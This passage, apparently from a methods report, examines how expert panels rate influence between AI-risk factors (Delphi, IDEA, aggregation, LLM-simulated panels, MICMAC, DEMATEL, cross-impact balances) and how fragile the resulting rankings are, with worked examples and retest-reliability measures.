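When experts move toward the panel's median only to conform, the panel looks surer but is no more accurate. Suppose seven experts rate a link 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the median is 2. If each then moves halfway to the median, the ratings become 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 2.5. The range has halved, but the median is still 2. The median can improve only if some experts move off it or across it, for instance because the two who rated the link 3 gave a reason that convinced the others.

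*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups beat the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat groups that talked freely in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They did not consistently beat groups using other structured procedures. These counts don't measure how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright warn that laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from the original design in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get. They think a well-run Delphi might do better than these versions.

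Woudenberg's earlier review (1991) was harsher. It found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments and concluded that panels reached consensus mainly through pressure to conform. Both sides have little evidence for such a widely used method. *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) cites an estimate of about 1,500 Delphi studies by 1979, while Rowe and Wright's tallies rest on 16 and eight comparisons. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, written to accompany their review, adds that the few validation studies often don't report their conditions, which makes it hard to tell what helps.

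In a newer experiment by Bolger and colleagues, participants made a forecast, saw the opinions of others and could then revise their forecast. They revised more often after seeing the opinions of a small or large group than of a medium-sized one. The size of the group had no effect on how much the forecasts improved.

All of this research needed questions with known answers. Feedback can help on such questions because some panellists know part of the answer and can share it. Perhaps nobody on the panel knows how racing affects regulation, in which case panellists have less to share. Delphi's advantage over simple averaging may therefore be smaller for influence ratings than in Rowe and Wright's studies.

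A team can test its panel for conformity by showing the experts, after the first round, the median and the written reasons for a random half of the links, and only the reasons for the other half. If the ratings converge just as much without the median, the experts are probably responding to the arguments. If they converge only where the experts saw the median, the later rounds add little, and the first-round ratings are the better record of what the panel thinks. As another safeguard, Beiderbeck and colleagues gave their panellists two arguments for and two against each statement at the start and asked for comments on both sides.

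### The IDEA protocol

Some procedures keep the discussion but don't aim for consensus. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) recommends the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) alongside Delphi to reduce biases such as forced consensus.

First, each expert investigates the question alone and writes down a private estimate. For a probability, she gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best estimate. Giving the extremes first makes her consider evidence in both directions before she settles on a number. For a quantity, such as the number of incidents a year, she also says how confident she is that the true value lies within her range.

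The organisers then show everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss them by email, by phone or in a room. A facilitator asks what could explain the highest and lowest answers, checks that everyone understands the question the same way and invites people to share evidence. The group doesn't have to agree. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, so nobody has to defend a change of mind in public. The organisers combine these second estimates, usually by averaging them.

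Discussion among experts can clear up misunderstandings while preserving real disagreements and the reasons for them. Suppose five experts estimate how many percentage points a serious incident would add to the probability of a new AI law. Their first answers are 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40, with an average of 20. During the discussion, the expert who said 30 realizes that she had counted bills that never passed, and she changes her answer to 15. The expert who said 40 keeps her answer because she is thinking of a country with a strong governing majority. The new average is 17.

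*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the SaferAI team adopted the IDEA protocol for its cyberattack models partly because data on harm from AI are so scarce. The protocol suits those models, which need a limited number of probabilities and quantities, but it is slow for a whole influence matrix. Twelve factors have 132 possible links, and discussing each for five minutes would take eleven hours. A panel can instead rate all the links privately, spend 100 minutes discussing the 20 with the widest spread of ratings, and then rate those 20 again.

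### Averaging, merging or drawing together

For most influence matrices, each expert fills in a matrix and the team averages the experts' ratings for each cell. A team can also have each expert draw a causal map, then join the maps at the factors they share and keep every link that anyone drew. Or the experts can meet in a workshop and draw one map together.

Suppose three experts rate the effect of racing on regulation 0, 0 and 3. Averaging gives 1, a weak effect that none of them believes exists. Merging keeps the link as one expert's strong claim. In a workshop, the third expert explains her rating, and the group may settle on anything from 0 to 3, depending on her argument and how forcefully she speaks.

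Vo, Poole and Courtney (2005), in *An Empirical Comparison of Collective Causal Mapping Approaches*, compared averaging, merging and workshops in two studies, using both objective and subjective measures. Averaging (which they call aggregate mapping) did best at the level of the group, and merging (congregate mapping) did best at the level of the whole organisation. Workshops were best at getting people to share knowledge. Vo and colleagues suggest combining a workshop with one of the other two methods. Their results are a guide to representing what a group or organisation thinks, but a map can do that well even if its causal links are wrong.

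Merging experts' maps also combines their mistakes. In the extreme case where ten experts each mark 20% of the 132 links between twelve factors at random, the chance that at least one of them marks a given link is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, so the merged map would contain about 118 links. If the team kept only links that at least five experts had marked, about four would remain. Real experts agree more than this, but a large panel's merged map will still contain too many links unless the team requires a minimum number of experts to have marked each one. That requirement also removes any link that only one specialist knows about.

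The three methods suit different stages. A panel on AI risk could average the private ratings to get its matrix, merge the maps to find links that only one or two people marked, and then hold a workshop on those links and the ones where the ratings are furthest apart. Collecting the private ratings first would let the team compare them with what the workshop decided.

### Why a mean can hide two camps

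Suppose twelve experts rate how regulation affects racing on a scale from −3 to +3. Six think rules slow the race and answer −2, and six think rules speed it up and answer +2. The mean is 0, which a reader will interpret as no effect, although all twelve experts think the effect is considerable.

The median can mislead too. If five experts rate a link 0 on an unsigned scale, one rates it 1 and six rate it 3, the median is 2, which none of them chose.

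The combined ranking of drivers can also put first a factor that no expert ranked first. In this example, two camps of six experts disagree about racing and regulation. The numbers are row totals, the sum of each factor's influence on the others.

| Factor | Camp A | Camp B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Regulation | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Capability | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Capability ranks first in the averaged matrix even though every expert ranked it second, so a policymaker who acts on the average will follow neither of the experts' theories of what drives AI risk.

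A study should therefore publish how many experts gave each score in every cell, along with each expert's full matrix, anonymized. Readers can't tell from the counts alone whether the experts who gave racing a 3 in one cell also did so in the next, so they can't tell whether the panel splits into camps. The full matrices also let readers calculate each expert's ranking. The study should include the matrices from before and after any discussion, with each expert's field, confidence and reasons. In a panel of twelve, a field and a country may be enough to identify someone, so broad labels such as "technical" and "policy" are safer. Saeri and colleagues have put the data from their 272 experts online, so others can look for such splits in the ratings of severity and responsibility.

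A calculation can preserve the experts' disagreement in its final result. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors turn each expert's estimates into a probability distribution, draw thousands of samples from the distributions and run them through the model. The final estimate of damage therefore covers a wider range when experts disagree. A team with an influence matrix could similarly draw one expert's whole matrix at random, repeatedly, and report how often each factor comes first. In the example above, racing and regulation would each come first half the time and capability never would.

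### Panels simulated by language models

Filling a large matrix takes many hours of experts' time, so some researchers have begun to replace the experts with a language model. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and the European and global context. They instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but required one agreed answer for each item.

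The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, then rated how every state of one factor affects every state of another, for use in a cross-impact balance. That makes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores from −3 to +3, each with a confidence code from 1 to 5. Few human panels would finish such a task. Anyone can read the reasons for a score in the project transcript, which runs to over 250,000 words including later stages. That would be roughly 130 words per score if all of it were about the matrix.

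Ross and Ross show that a model can complete the procedure and document it. They did not compare its scores with those of human experts, so they give no evidence that the scores are right. Their calculation varies each score at random, by more when the confidence code is low, to see which scenarios remain. The same model assigned the confidence codes, so a wrong score it gave with high confidence would hardly vary.

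Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, consulted human experts, but about risks rather than influence between factors. Six simulated participants, all run on GPT-4.1 mini, each listed the consequences of four uses of AI, such as a talking toy and a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, and then the consequences of those consequences. The team ran this 30 times for each use. The team also had 42 experts and 42 laypeople do the same exercise, some with AI help. Then 170 experts rated the risks from the simulated participants, and another 120 rated the risks from people.

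Experts judged 93% of the risks that simulated participants listed to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. For the risks that people listed, the share was mostly between 12% and 63%. Experts rated the risks people listed as less original but more likely and more severe. Different experts rated the two sets, so some of the difference may come from the raters.

Seven senior specialists also reviewed the lists and rejected some of the causal claims. One doubted that chatbots imitating the dead could cause social cohesion to collapse, and another thought it a stretch to blame the companies that make them for suicides. The specialists added 19 risks that the model had missed, including that a child might tell only the toy that someone is hurting them. Across all its runs, the model produced few technical risks and no environmental ones. The mix of topics hardly changed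 between runs, so more runs would not have filled these gaps.

The views of a simulated panel also depend on its instructions. Fröhling and colleagues gave each simulated participant a one- or two-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks. When attitudes were assigned, the pessimists mostly produced risks and the optimists produced more benefits. A team that assigns attitudes this way therefore largely decides in the prompt how worried the panel will be.

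### Why agreement among runs is not agreement among experts

If a model gives racing's effect on safety spending a 3 in 95 of 100 runs, that is like one expert giving the same answer 95 times with no memory of her earlier answers, rather than 95 experts agreeing. Every run uses the same model with the same training, and the runs differ only through the randomness in how it picks its words. Averaging them removes the randomness but not the model's own error. Giving the runs different personas changes their answers, but all the personas draw on the same knowledge.

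Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On one set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. For human judges on three sets of such items, Kohli's figures for the equivalent number of independent judges are between 4.0 and 5.8.

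Forecasting is closer to what an AI panel does, and the models' errors are even more alike there. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three models from different companies answered 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The three were therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with an error correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the human range, would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

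Choosing better models for the panel may not prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers several hundred models, reports that the more accurate ones make more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports shared errors in a specialist subject. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was correct, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer.

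These tests all had correct answers or a large human majority to compare with, which influence ratings lack. A team that simulates a panel would see the simulated experts agree but could not tell if they shared a mistake. It should report simulated ratings as one source, separately from its human experts' ratings, and never count each run as a panellist.

Simulated experts are more useful for broadening what human experts consider. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, experts working alone listed 7 to 17 risks for each use of AI, while those who could ask a model for suggestions listed 23 to 32. For an influence matrix, the team could have a model argue for the links that every expert scored 0, once the experts have rated all the links. The experts would read the arguments and decide whether to change any scores. The team could then compare the new scores with the original ones to see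 which changes the model had prompted.

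## Calculating the main drivers from the ratings

Once a team has combined its panel's ratings into one influence matrix, it can rank the factors by adding up the rows and columns. A factor's row total, called its active sum, measures how strongly it influences the other factors. Its column total, called its passive sum, measures how strongly they influence it. Here is the invented matrix again with both totals.

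| Cause ↓ / Effect → | Racing | Capability | Safety spending | Regulation | Incidents | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Capability | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Safety spending | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Regulation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Incidents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Passive sum | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | |

By this measure racing is the main driver, one point ahead of capability, and incidents are the factor that the others affect most.

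### The chart of influence and dependence

Teams usually plot each factor on a chart with its passive sum on the horizontal axis and its active sum on the vertical axis. Two lines, often drawn at the averages, divide the factors into four groups. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) calls the groups driving, linkage, dependent and autonomous. *Analyzing Cross-impact Matrices for Managerial Decision-making Problems with the DEMATEL Approach*, by Tripathi, Bachmann and colleagues, uses other names for similar groups and gives managers advice about each.

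| Group | Influence on others | Influence received | Advice to managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | High | Low | Use these factors to steer the system |
| Linkage | High | High | Watch these most closely, since a change in them spreads and comes back |
| Dependent | Low | High | Monitor these as results |
| Autonomous | Low | Low | Leave these out |

In the invented matrix, the average is 6 on both axes. Racing and capability are driving factors, and safety spending is a dependent factor. Regulation and incidents both have an active sum of 6, so their group depends on whether 6 counts as high or low. If it counts as high, regulation is a driving factor and incidents are a linkage factor.

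If the panel had rated regulation's effect on safety spending 1 instead of 2, regulation's active sum would fall to 5, the average would fall to 5.8, and regulation would become autonomous. Readers would then conclude that regulation can be left out of the analysis, rather than that it is a lever. Tripathi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding a fifth group in the middle of the chart, and they say that nothing definite can be concluded about the factors in it. They also let the team choose the borders between groups, so a study should report both its borders and the sums.

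### Counting indirect influence with MICMAC

Active sums leave out indirect influence, which MICMAC includes by multiplying the matrix by itself. For each pair of factors, the procedure takes every path with one factor in between, multiplies the two ratings along the path, and adds up the results. Racing's influence on regulation comes out as follows:

- through capability, 3 × 1 = 3
- through safety spending, 2 × 0 = 0
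- through incidents, 2 × 3 = 6

The squared matrix therefore has a 9 in this cell, although the panel rated the direct effect only 1. The panel thinks racing does little to bring about regulation directly but much more by causing incidents.

Multiplying each rating in a row by the active sum of the affected factor, then adding the results, gives that row's total in the squared matrix without squaring the matrix. For racing, this gives 3 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 6 + 2 × 6 = 45. Multiplying the squared matrix by the original matrix counts paths of three links, and each further multiplication adds one link.

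| Factor | Active sum | Squared | Third power | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8 | 45 | 266 | 1,513 |
| Capability | 7 | 43 | 240 | 1,406 |
| Regulation | 6 | 35 | 203 | 1,174 |
| Incidents | 6 | 32 | 188 | 1,089 |
| Safety spending | 3 | 19 | 107 | 616 |

The totals have no meaning of their own, so teams look only at the order. Here the order barely changes, except that regulation moves ahead of incidents.

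Racing's lead over capability in the squared matrix comes entirely from feedback loops. Racing has 45 points, but 10 of them come from its influence on itself, for instance by raising capability, which raises racing. Capability has 43 points, including 8 from such loops. Without the loops, both have 35. A team may want to count feedback, since a factor that reinforces itself can matter a great deal, but it should know that MICMAC scores include it.

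### How one rating can change the main driver

Suppose the panel had rated racing's effect on capability 2 instead of 3 and left everything else alone.

| Factor | Active sum | Squared | Third power | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 7 | 38 | 215 | 1,184 |
| Capability | 7 | 41 | 221 | 1,244 |
| Regulation | 6 | 33 | 186 | 1,032 |
| Incidents | 6 | 31 | 175 | 979 |
| Safety spending | 3 | 19 | 103 | 571 |

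Racing and capability now tie on active sums, and capability leads at every higher power in the table. Racing loses 7 points in the squared matrix, because the lost point is multiplied by capability's active sum, while capability loses only 2. Changing one cell by one point has changed the main driver, and individual experts' ratings can easily vary by that much.

When ratings are averaged, a different factor ranks first in the squared matrix if the average for this cell falls below 2.6. In a panel of twelve where everyone answers 2 or 3, this happens when at least five people choose 2.

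Of the 34 ways to change one cell of the invented matrix by one point while staying on the scale, five put capability ahead of racing in the squared matrix. All five are in the rows for racing and capability. Real panels, though, err in many cells at once. Suppose twelve experts rate every cell, their ratings of each cell have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in different cells are independent. Each average then has a standard error of about 0.3. By a rough calculation, capability has about a one in four chance of coming out ahead even if racing truly leads by the margin in the first table.

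Small changes can also alter the rankings from larger matrices. In *Sensitivity analysis in the Scenario Method*, Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues used a computer search to find the small changes that would most disturb the MICMAC rankings for a 50-factor matrix on the future of rural areas. Changing one of the 2,500 cells, the effect of food demand on how the territory is administered, from 0 to 1 moved food demand from 29th to 27th in influence and administrative organisation from 49th to 45th in dependence. Two factors also swapped 11th and 12th place in indirect influence, but the top of the rankings stayed the same. Changing fewer than four cells could reshuffle the two indirect rankings much more widely. The search looked for the worst cases, so typical mistakes would do less damage, but a team can't tell from the ranking alone which kind of mistake its panel has made.

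A team can run the same test on its own matrix by changing each cell by one point in turn and recording which changes produce a new leader. The panel should discuss those cells again.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Adding the ratings treats a 3 as three times a 1. The panel only said that strong is more than moderate and moderate more than weak. With the percentage ranges in the questionnaire proposed earlier, typical weak, moderate and strong changes might be 5%, 30% and 75%, which makes a strong effect worth fifteen weak ones. With these values in place of 1, 2 and 3, the active sums become:

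| Factor | With 1, 2 and 3 | With 5, 30 and 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8 | 140 |
| Capability | 7 | 115 |
| Incidents | 6 | 110 |
| Regulation | 6 | 70 |
| Safety spending | 3 | 35 |

Incidents were tied with regulation and are now far ahead. Some versions of MICMAC instead reduce every rating to 0 or 1, so only the presence of a link counts. Racing, capability and regulation each affect all four other factors, so in those versions they tie for first at every power of the matrix.

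MICMAC also multiplies strengths along a chain. Two moderate links give 2 × 2 = 4, which is more than the 3 for a strong direct effect. Two weak links give 1 × 1 = 1, so a chain of weak links scores the same as a single weak link, however long it is. But if a weak link passes on about 5% of a change, two in a row pass on only about 0.25%.

Each power of the matrix counts only chains of one exact length. The eighth power therefore leaves out direct effects and counts only chains of eight links, many of which go round the same loop several times. If incidents take a year to produce a law and the law takes another year to affect developers, few eight-link chains will finish before the date in the questionnaire.

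The ratings have no sign either, so the calculation can't account for effects that cancel. Capability raises racing directly. It also causes incidents, which lead to regulation, which may slow racing. When the matrix is cubed, this second route adds 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 points to capability's influence, although it works against the first. Tripathi and colleagues list matrices with negative values as future work.

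Multiplication also makes double counting worse. If an expert rated racing's influence on incidents as 2 because she was thinking of the route through capability, squaring the matrix adds 3 × 3 = 9 for the same route. Tripathi and colleagues warn that the results are useless or wrong when experts enter indirect effects as direct ones.

Finally, if the panel misses a link and rates it 0, the calculation leaves out every path that runs through that link. In the invented matrix, incidents have no effect on capability. If the true rating were 1, because companies delay new models after an accident, incidents would gain 7 points in the squared matrix and overtake regulation. Missed links matter most in matrices with few links, where each one carries a larger share of the paths.

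### When the rankings settle

MICMAC is supposed to keep multiplying the influence matrix by itself until the order of the factors stops changing. Villacorta and colleagues give 7 or 8 as the usual power, while *Indirect Influences* (2009) describes using a fixed power of 4 or 5. Tripathi and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Coates and Godet for the claim that the order generally becomes stable above the fifth power.

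Sometimes it never does. Suppose a matrix has only four links: racing affects regulation and incidents by 2 each, regulation affects racing by 3, and incidents affect racing by 1.

| Factor | Active sum | Squared | Third power | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| Regulation | 3 | 12 | 24 | 96 |
| Incidents | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

Racing ranks first at every odd power of the matrix and regulation at every even power. This pattern repeats because every loop in the matrix passes through racing and takes two steps. A team would therefore name racing as the main driver if it stopped at the seventh power, but regulation if it stopped at the eighth.

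Jodlbauer, Tripathi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of cross impact matrices*, found that a stable order doesn't always exist and that matrices with more direct links are less likely to be unstable. In the small example, one link from regulation to incidents is enough to make the order settle. They advise managers whose ranking won't settle to add further links, on the assumption that the matrix was incomplete. This advice is sound only if the experts believe in the new links, because almost any extra link can produce a stable ranking, including a false one.

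The numbers come from the companion paper by Tripathi and colleagues, which measured how much the ranking changes when a team counts indirect effects. They generated about 600,000 random matrices of 20 to 100 factors, with between 5% and 100% of the cells filled, and compared each factor's rank with and without indirect effects. They ranked factors by the active sum divided by the passive sum, and by the product of the two. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, ranged from about 0.62 to 0.99 and was lowest for matrices with about 30 filled cells. When only 5–25% of the cells were filled, more than half of the matrices had at least one factor that switched between mainly influencing and mainly influenced. Indirect effects therefore matter most in the sparse matrices that Arcade and colleagues recommend.

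The switch was usually small, at most about 5% of the factors. The matrices were also random, whereas experts' ratings have some pattern. The results show that the choice of method can matter, but not which method is right, because a random matrix has no true ranking.

### DEMATEL and fuzzy MICMAC

DEMATEL (short for decision-making trial and evaluation laboratory) avoids the problem of choosing a power by adding up all of them. It first divides every rating by the largest row or column total, here 8, which makes long chains count for less. If D is the matrix after this division and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), the total influence is

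D + D² + D³ + … = D × (I − D)⁻¹

For the invented matrix, DEMATEL's row totals are 3.56 for racing, 3.25 for capability, 2.72 for regulation, 2.57 for incidents and 1.42 for safety spending. The order is the same as MICMAC's and just as fragile, because lowering racing's effect on capability to 2 puts capability ahead of racing by 2.94 to 2.84. DEMATEL handles chains of influence more sensibly, but it still treats the experts' ratings of 1, 2 and 3 as exact amounts.

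*Analytical comparison of cross impact steady state, DEMATEL, and page rank* (2023) reports that the two methods and Google's PageRank order the same factors quite differently because they rest on different assumptions. A team that runs only one method can't see these differences, and running two takes a few minutes.

Fuzzy MICMAC is meant to account for the vagueness of words. Villacorta and colleagues let experts answer "weak" or "strong", then represent each word by the lowest, most typical and highest values it could mean. The calculation adds and multiplies these triplets. In the 50-factor study, the fuzzy and ordinary versions ranked the same factor first, but the factor that ordinary MICMAC ranked second came fifth in the fuzzy version. The method also translates its results back into words, and it labelled the indirect influence of all ten leading factors "weak". Villacorta and colleagues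 acknowledge that this step needs more work. Even if it worked perfectly, the fuzzy numbers would describe how vague a word is, not how likely an expert is to have chosen the wrong one.

### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance analysis looks for consistent combinations of states instead of ranking factors. Experts are usually asked to suppose that "the only piece of information about the system is that" one factor is in a certain state, and to rate whether this favours or counts against a given state of another factor. Stankov, Useche and colleagues (2021) describe this question in *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis*, with ratings from −2 to +2. Because the questions are tiring, they had experts pick from a set of graphs instead. A graph can show, for example, that frequent incidents push strongly for strict rules while rare incidents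 don't push as strongly for lax ones.

The method then adds up the pushes on each state. Suppose incidents are frequent and racing is fierce.

| | Strict regulation | Lax regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent incidents | +2 | −2 |
| Fierce racing | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 |

Strict regulation has more support than lax regulation, so a scenario with frequent incidents, fierce racing and lax regulation is inconsistent. The other factors need the same check. Suppose fierce racing contributes +2 to frequent incidents and −2 to rare ones, while strict regulation contributes −1 and +1. Frequent incidents then score +1 and rare ones −1, even under strict regulation. If the team treats fierce racing as given, the only consistent scenario has strict regulation and frequent incidents.

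If the experts instead think incidents have only a weak influence, rated +1 for strict rules and −1 for lax ones, strict and lax regulation both total 0. The method allows ties, so lax regulation with frequent incidents becomes a second consistent scenario, assuming lax rules make incidents more likely. Weakening the influence by one point therefore gives two possible futures instead of one, and they differ in whether governments act.

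Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, measures how close a scenario is to such a change. His consistency margin for a factor is the total for its chosen state minus the total for the best alternative. For strict regulation, this is 1 − (−1) = 2 before the cut and 0 after. A scenario's margin is the smallest margin among its factors. He also draws many versions of the matrix at random from a range of plausible scores and checks which outcomes appear in only some of them. A team that publishes two or three scenarios should give their margins, because a scenario with a margin of 0 or 1 may be included only because of one hesitant expert's scores.

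Adding the scores again treats them as quantities, with a +2 counting as exactly twice a +1. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, point out that multiplying every score by the same number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged, but stretching only part of the scale may change them. If three factors push weakly against strict rules (−1 each) and incidents push strongly for them (+2), strict rules total −1 and lose. If a strong push is worth four weak ones, they total +1 and win.

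The method can check every combination of states, while a person cannot weigh all the links between factors at once. Weimer-Jehle notes that ten factors with three states each form about 59,000 combinations, and that about half of the 90 possible links between ten factors typically matter. But the panel has to rate every pair of states, which takes 810 scores for ten factors. Broll, Blumberg and Weber (2020), in *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, reduce the work by first ranking a longer list of factors by direct and indirect influence and then rating states only for the few main drivers. The Iranian study of AI development used a similar sequence. This saves the experts' time, but the choice of factors in the scenarios then depends on an unreliable ranking. A team should keep any factor that a one-point change would have brought onto the short list.

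### Organising a discussion or measuring influence

Defenders of these methods often reply that the calculation is meant to organise discussion, make experts state their assumptions, and help them notice consequences they had missed, not to measure anything. Weimer-Jehle makes a related argument for including factors that nobody can measure, because a precise model without them may be more misleading than a rough one that includes them.

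This is a good defence when the people who gave the ratings also use the results. Suppose a panel expects racing to come first, but the calculation puts capability first. The panel can trace the difference to its rating of racing's effect on capability, and members then have to say whether developers would build more capable models almost as fast without rivals. That discussion is useful whatever the true rating is. A fragile ranking even helps here, because it shows which disagreements matter.

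The defence fails once people outside the team use the ranking. A minister who reads that racing is the main driver of AI risk doesn't know that the answer depended on one cell, and will take it as a finding about AI. The defence also fails when the team itself treats the output as a measurement, as the Iranian researchers did with the scenario they called most probable. Ross, who develops cross-impact balances, says that treating their pathways as "policy-grade outputs" overstates what they can support, and he recommends using them for exploration and stress-testing.

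Weimer-Jehle also reports that the researcher Vanessa Schweizer defends the method by comparing it to "mechanical reasoning" in psychology, where formal rules for combining case data have predicted outcomes better than experts' overall impressions. The comparison supports using a computer to combine the ratings, because it applies the same rule to every scenario. But the ratings themselves still lack support, because experts rating AI risk factors, unlike the psychologists, usually have no later outcomes to check their ratings against.

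## Testing whether experts give the same ratings twice and agree with each other

A team can find out within a few weeks whether its experts repeat their own ratings and how closely they agree with one another, even if it has no later outcomes to check the ratings against. If consistency or agreement is low, a second round or a different panel could easily have produced a different ranking.

### How to run a retest

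In a retest, the same experts rate the same links again without seeing their first answers. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, seven software consultants estimated how many hours each of 60 programming tasks would take them, in three half-day sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, at different places in the list, so that the consultants would be unlikely to recognise them. A panel on AI risk can hide repeated links in the same way, for example among new questions about a longer time horizon.

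Two to four weeks between the two rounds of ratings is a sensible compromise, because experts remember their answers after a short gap and AI changes during a long one. Few people will remember 132 scores for two weeks or more. StrokEngine's *Test-retest reliability*, a page on a stroke rehabilitation website, also warns that practice effects can make ratings look more reliable than they are.

The team can ask experts to repeat a few complete rows of the matrix instead of all of it. Hodgkinson and colleagues found that people dislike judging every pair of factors even once, so many experts would refuse to do it twice. Complete rows work better than scattered links because the team can then compare active sums as well as single ratings. With twelve factors, three rows make 33 links, or about 40 minutes at the pace of Lyly's students. Two of the rows should be for the two leading factors and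 the third for a factor near the bottom, because a correlation needs both high and low ratings.

Thirty-three links are too few to judge how consistent one expert is. If her two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. For the average of twelve such experts, the range narrows to roughly 0.53 to 0.66.

### Which figures to report

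In *How perceived causal networks can complement case conceptualization*, psychologists Vogel, Blanken and colleagues (2025) recommend scoring a retest with a within-person Spearman correlation. This measures how similarly one expert's first and second ratings order the links. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Because the correlation uses only the order, it doesn't assume that a rating of 3 means three times as much influence as a 1. The team does the same for the active sums, then averages each correlation over the experts.

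Correlating the two rounds across experts separately for each link works less well. If all twelve experts rated a link 3 in both rounds, every expert would have repeated their rating exactly, but the correlation would be undefined because the ratings don't vary.

Suppose one expert fills in the invented matrix and rates it again a month later. Each cell below shows her first rating, then her second.

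| Cause ↓ / Effect → | Racing | Capability | Safety spending | Regulation | Incidents | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | – | 3 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 8 |
| Capability | 2 → 3 | – | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 7 → 6 |
| Safety spending | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | – | 0 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Regulation | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | – | 1 → 1 | 6 → 6 |
| Incidents | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | – | 6 → 5 |

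She changed 12 of her 20 ratings, each by one point. The Spearman correlation is 0.65 for the single ratings and 0.92 for the active sums.

A correlation can miss a change that affects every rating. If she had rated every link exactly one point higher the second time, the correlation would still be 1. Hopkins, in *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science*, therefore lists two other measures beside it. One is the change in the average, which here fell from 1.5 to 1.4. The other is the typical error, which is how much one person's repeated scores vary. To calculate it, the team divides the standard deviation of the differences between the rounds by √2. The result here is 0.56 of a point, which is a lot on a scale with only four values.

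Empty cells cause the opposite problem. Suppose the matrix had 40 more links and the expert rated all of them 0 both times. The correlation for single ratings would rise from 0.65 to 0.93, although her ratings of the links she thinks exist would be no more consistent. In a matrix with 80% zeros, a high retest correlation may show little except that she remembers which factors are unrelated. A team should calculate the correlation with and without the links that she rated 0 in both rounds.

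### What retests of causal ratings have found

The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. Some therapists ask patients to rate how much each of their symptoms causes each of the others, to learn which symptoms keep the others going. The ratings form an influence matrix with symptoms in place of risk factors. Psychologists call a symptom's total influence on the others its out-degree centrality, which is the same as an active sum.

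Klintwall, Bellander and Cervin (2021), in *Perceived Causal Problem Networks*, tested 231 people who had screened positive for depression. Each person picked 7 to 15 problems from a list of 26, such as worrying and poor sleep. For each problem, they chose up to three causes and divided 100 percentage points among those causes and an option for other causes. They rated the same problems again in the same sitting. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.53 for single links and 0.81 for how influential each problem was overall.

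Both figures probably overstate reliability. The two rounds were only minutes apart, and Klintwall and co-authors expected the correlations to drop over days or weeks. The measure of overall influence included how severe each problem was, so part of the 0.81 comes from people repeating their severity ratings. Before the analysis, the researchers also removed eight people who had suddenly started answering 0 to one question after another in the second round. Experts on an AI risk panel may tire in a similar way, and the panel should report how many it leaves out.

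Later studies left more time between ratings. Kaariniemi, Bosund and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived causal networks created using structured interviews*, interviewed 21 adolescents twice within a week. Reichert, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived causal networks in patients with fibromyalgia and depression*, interviewed 100 patients twice, a week apart. Half had depression and half had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. Each patient rated the 90 possible links between ten symptoms.

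| Study | People | Gap between rounds | Single links | Overall influence |
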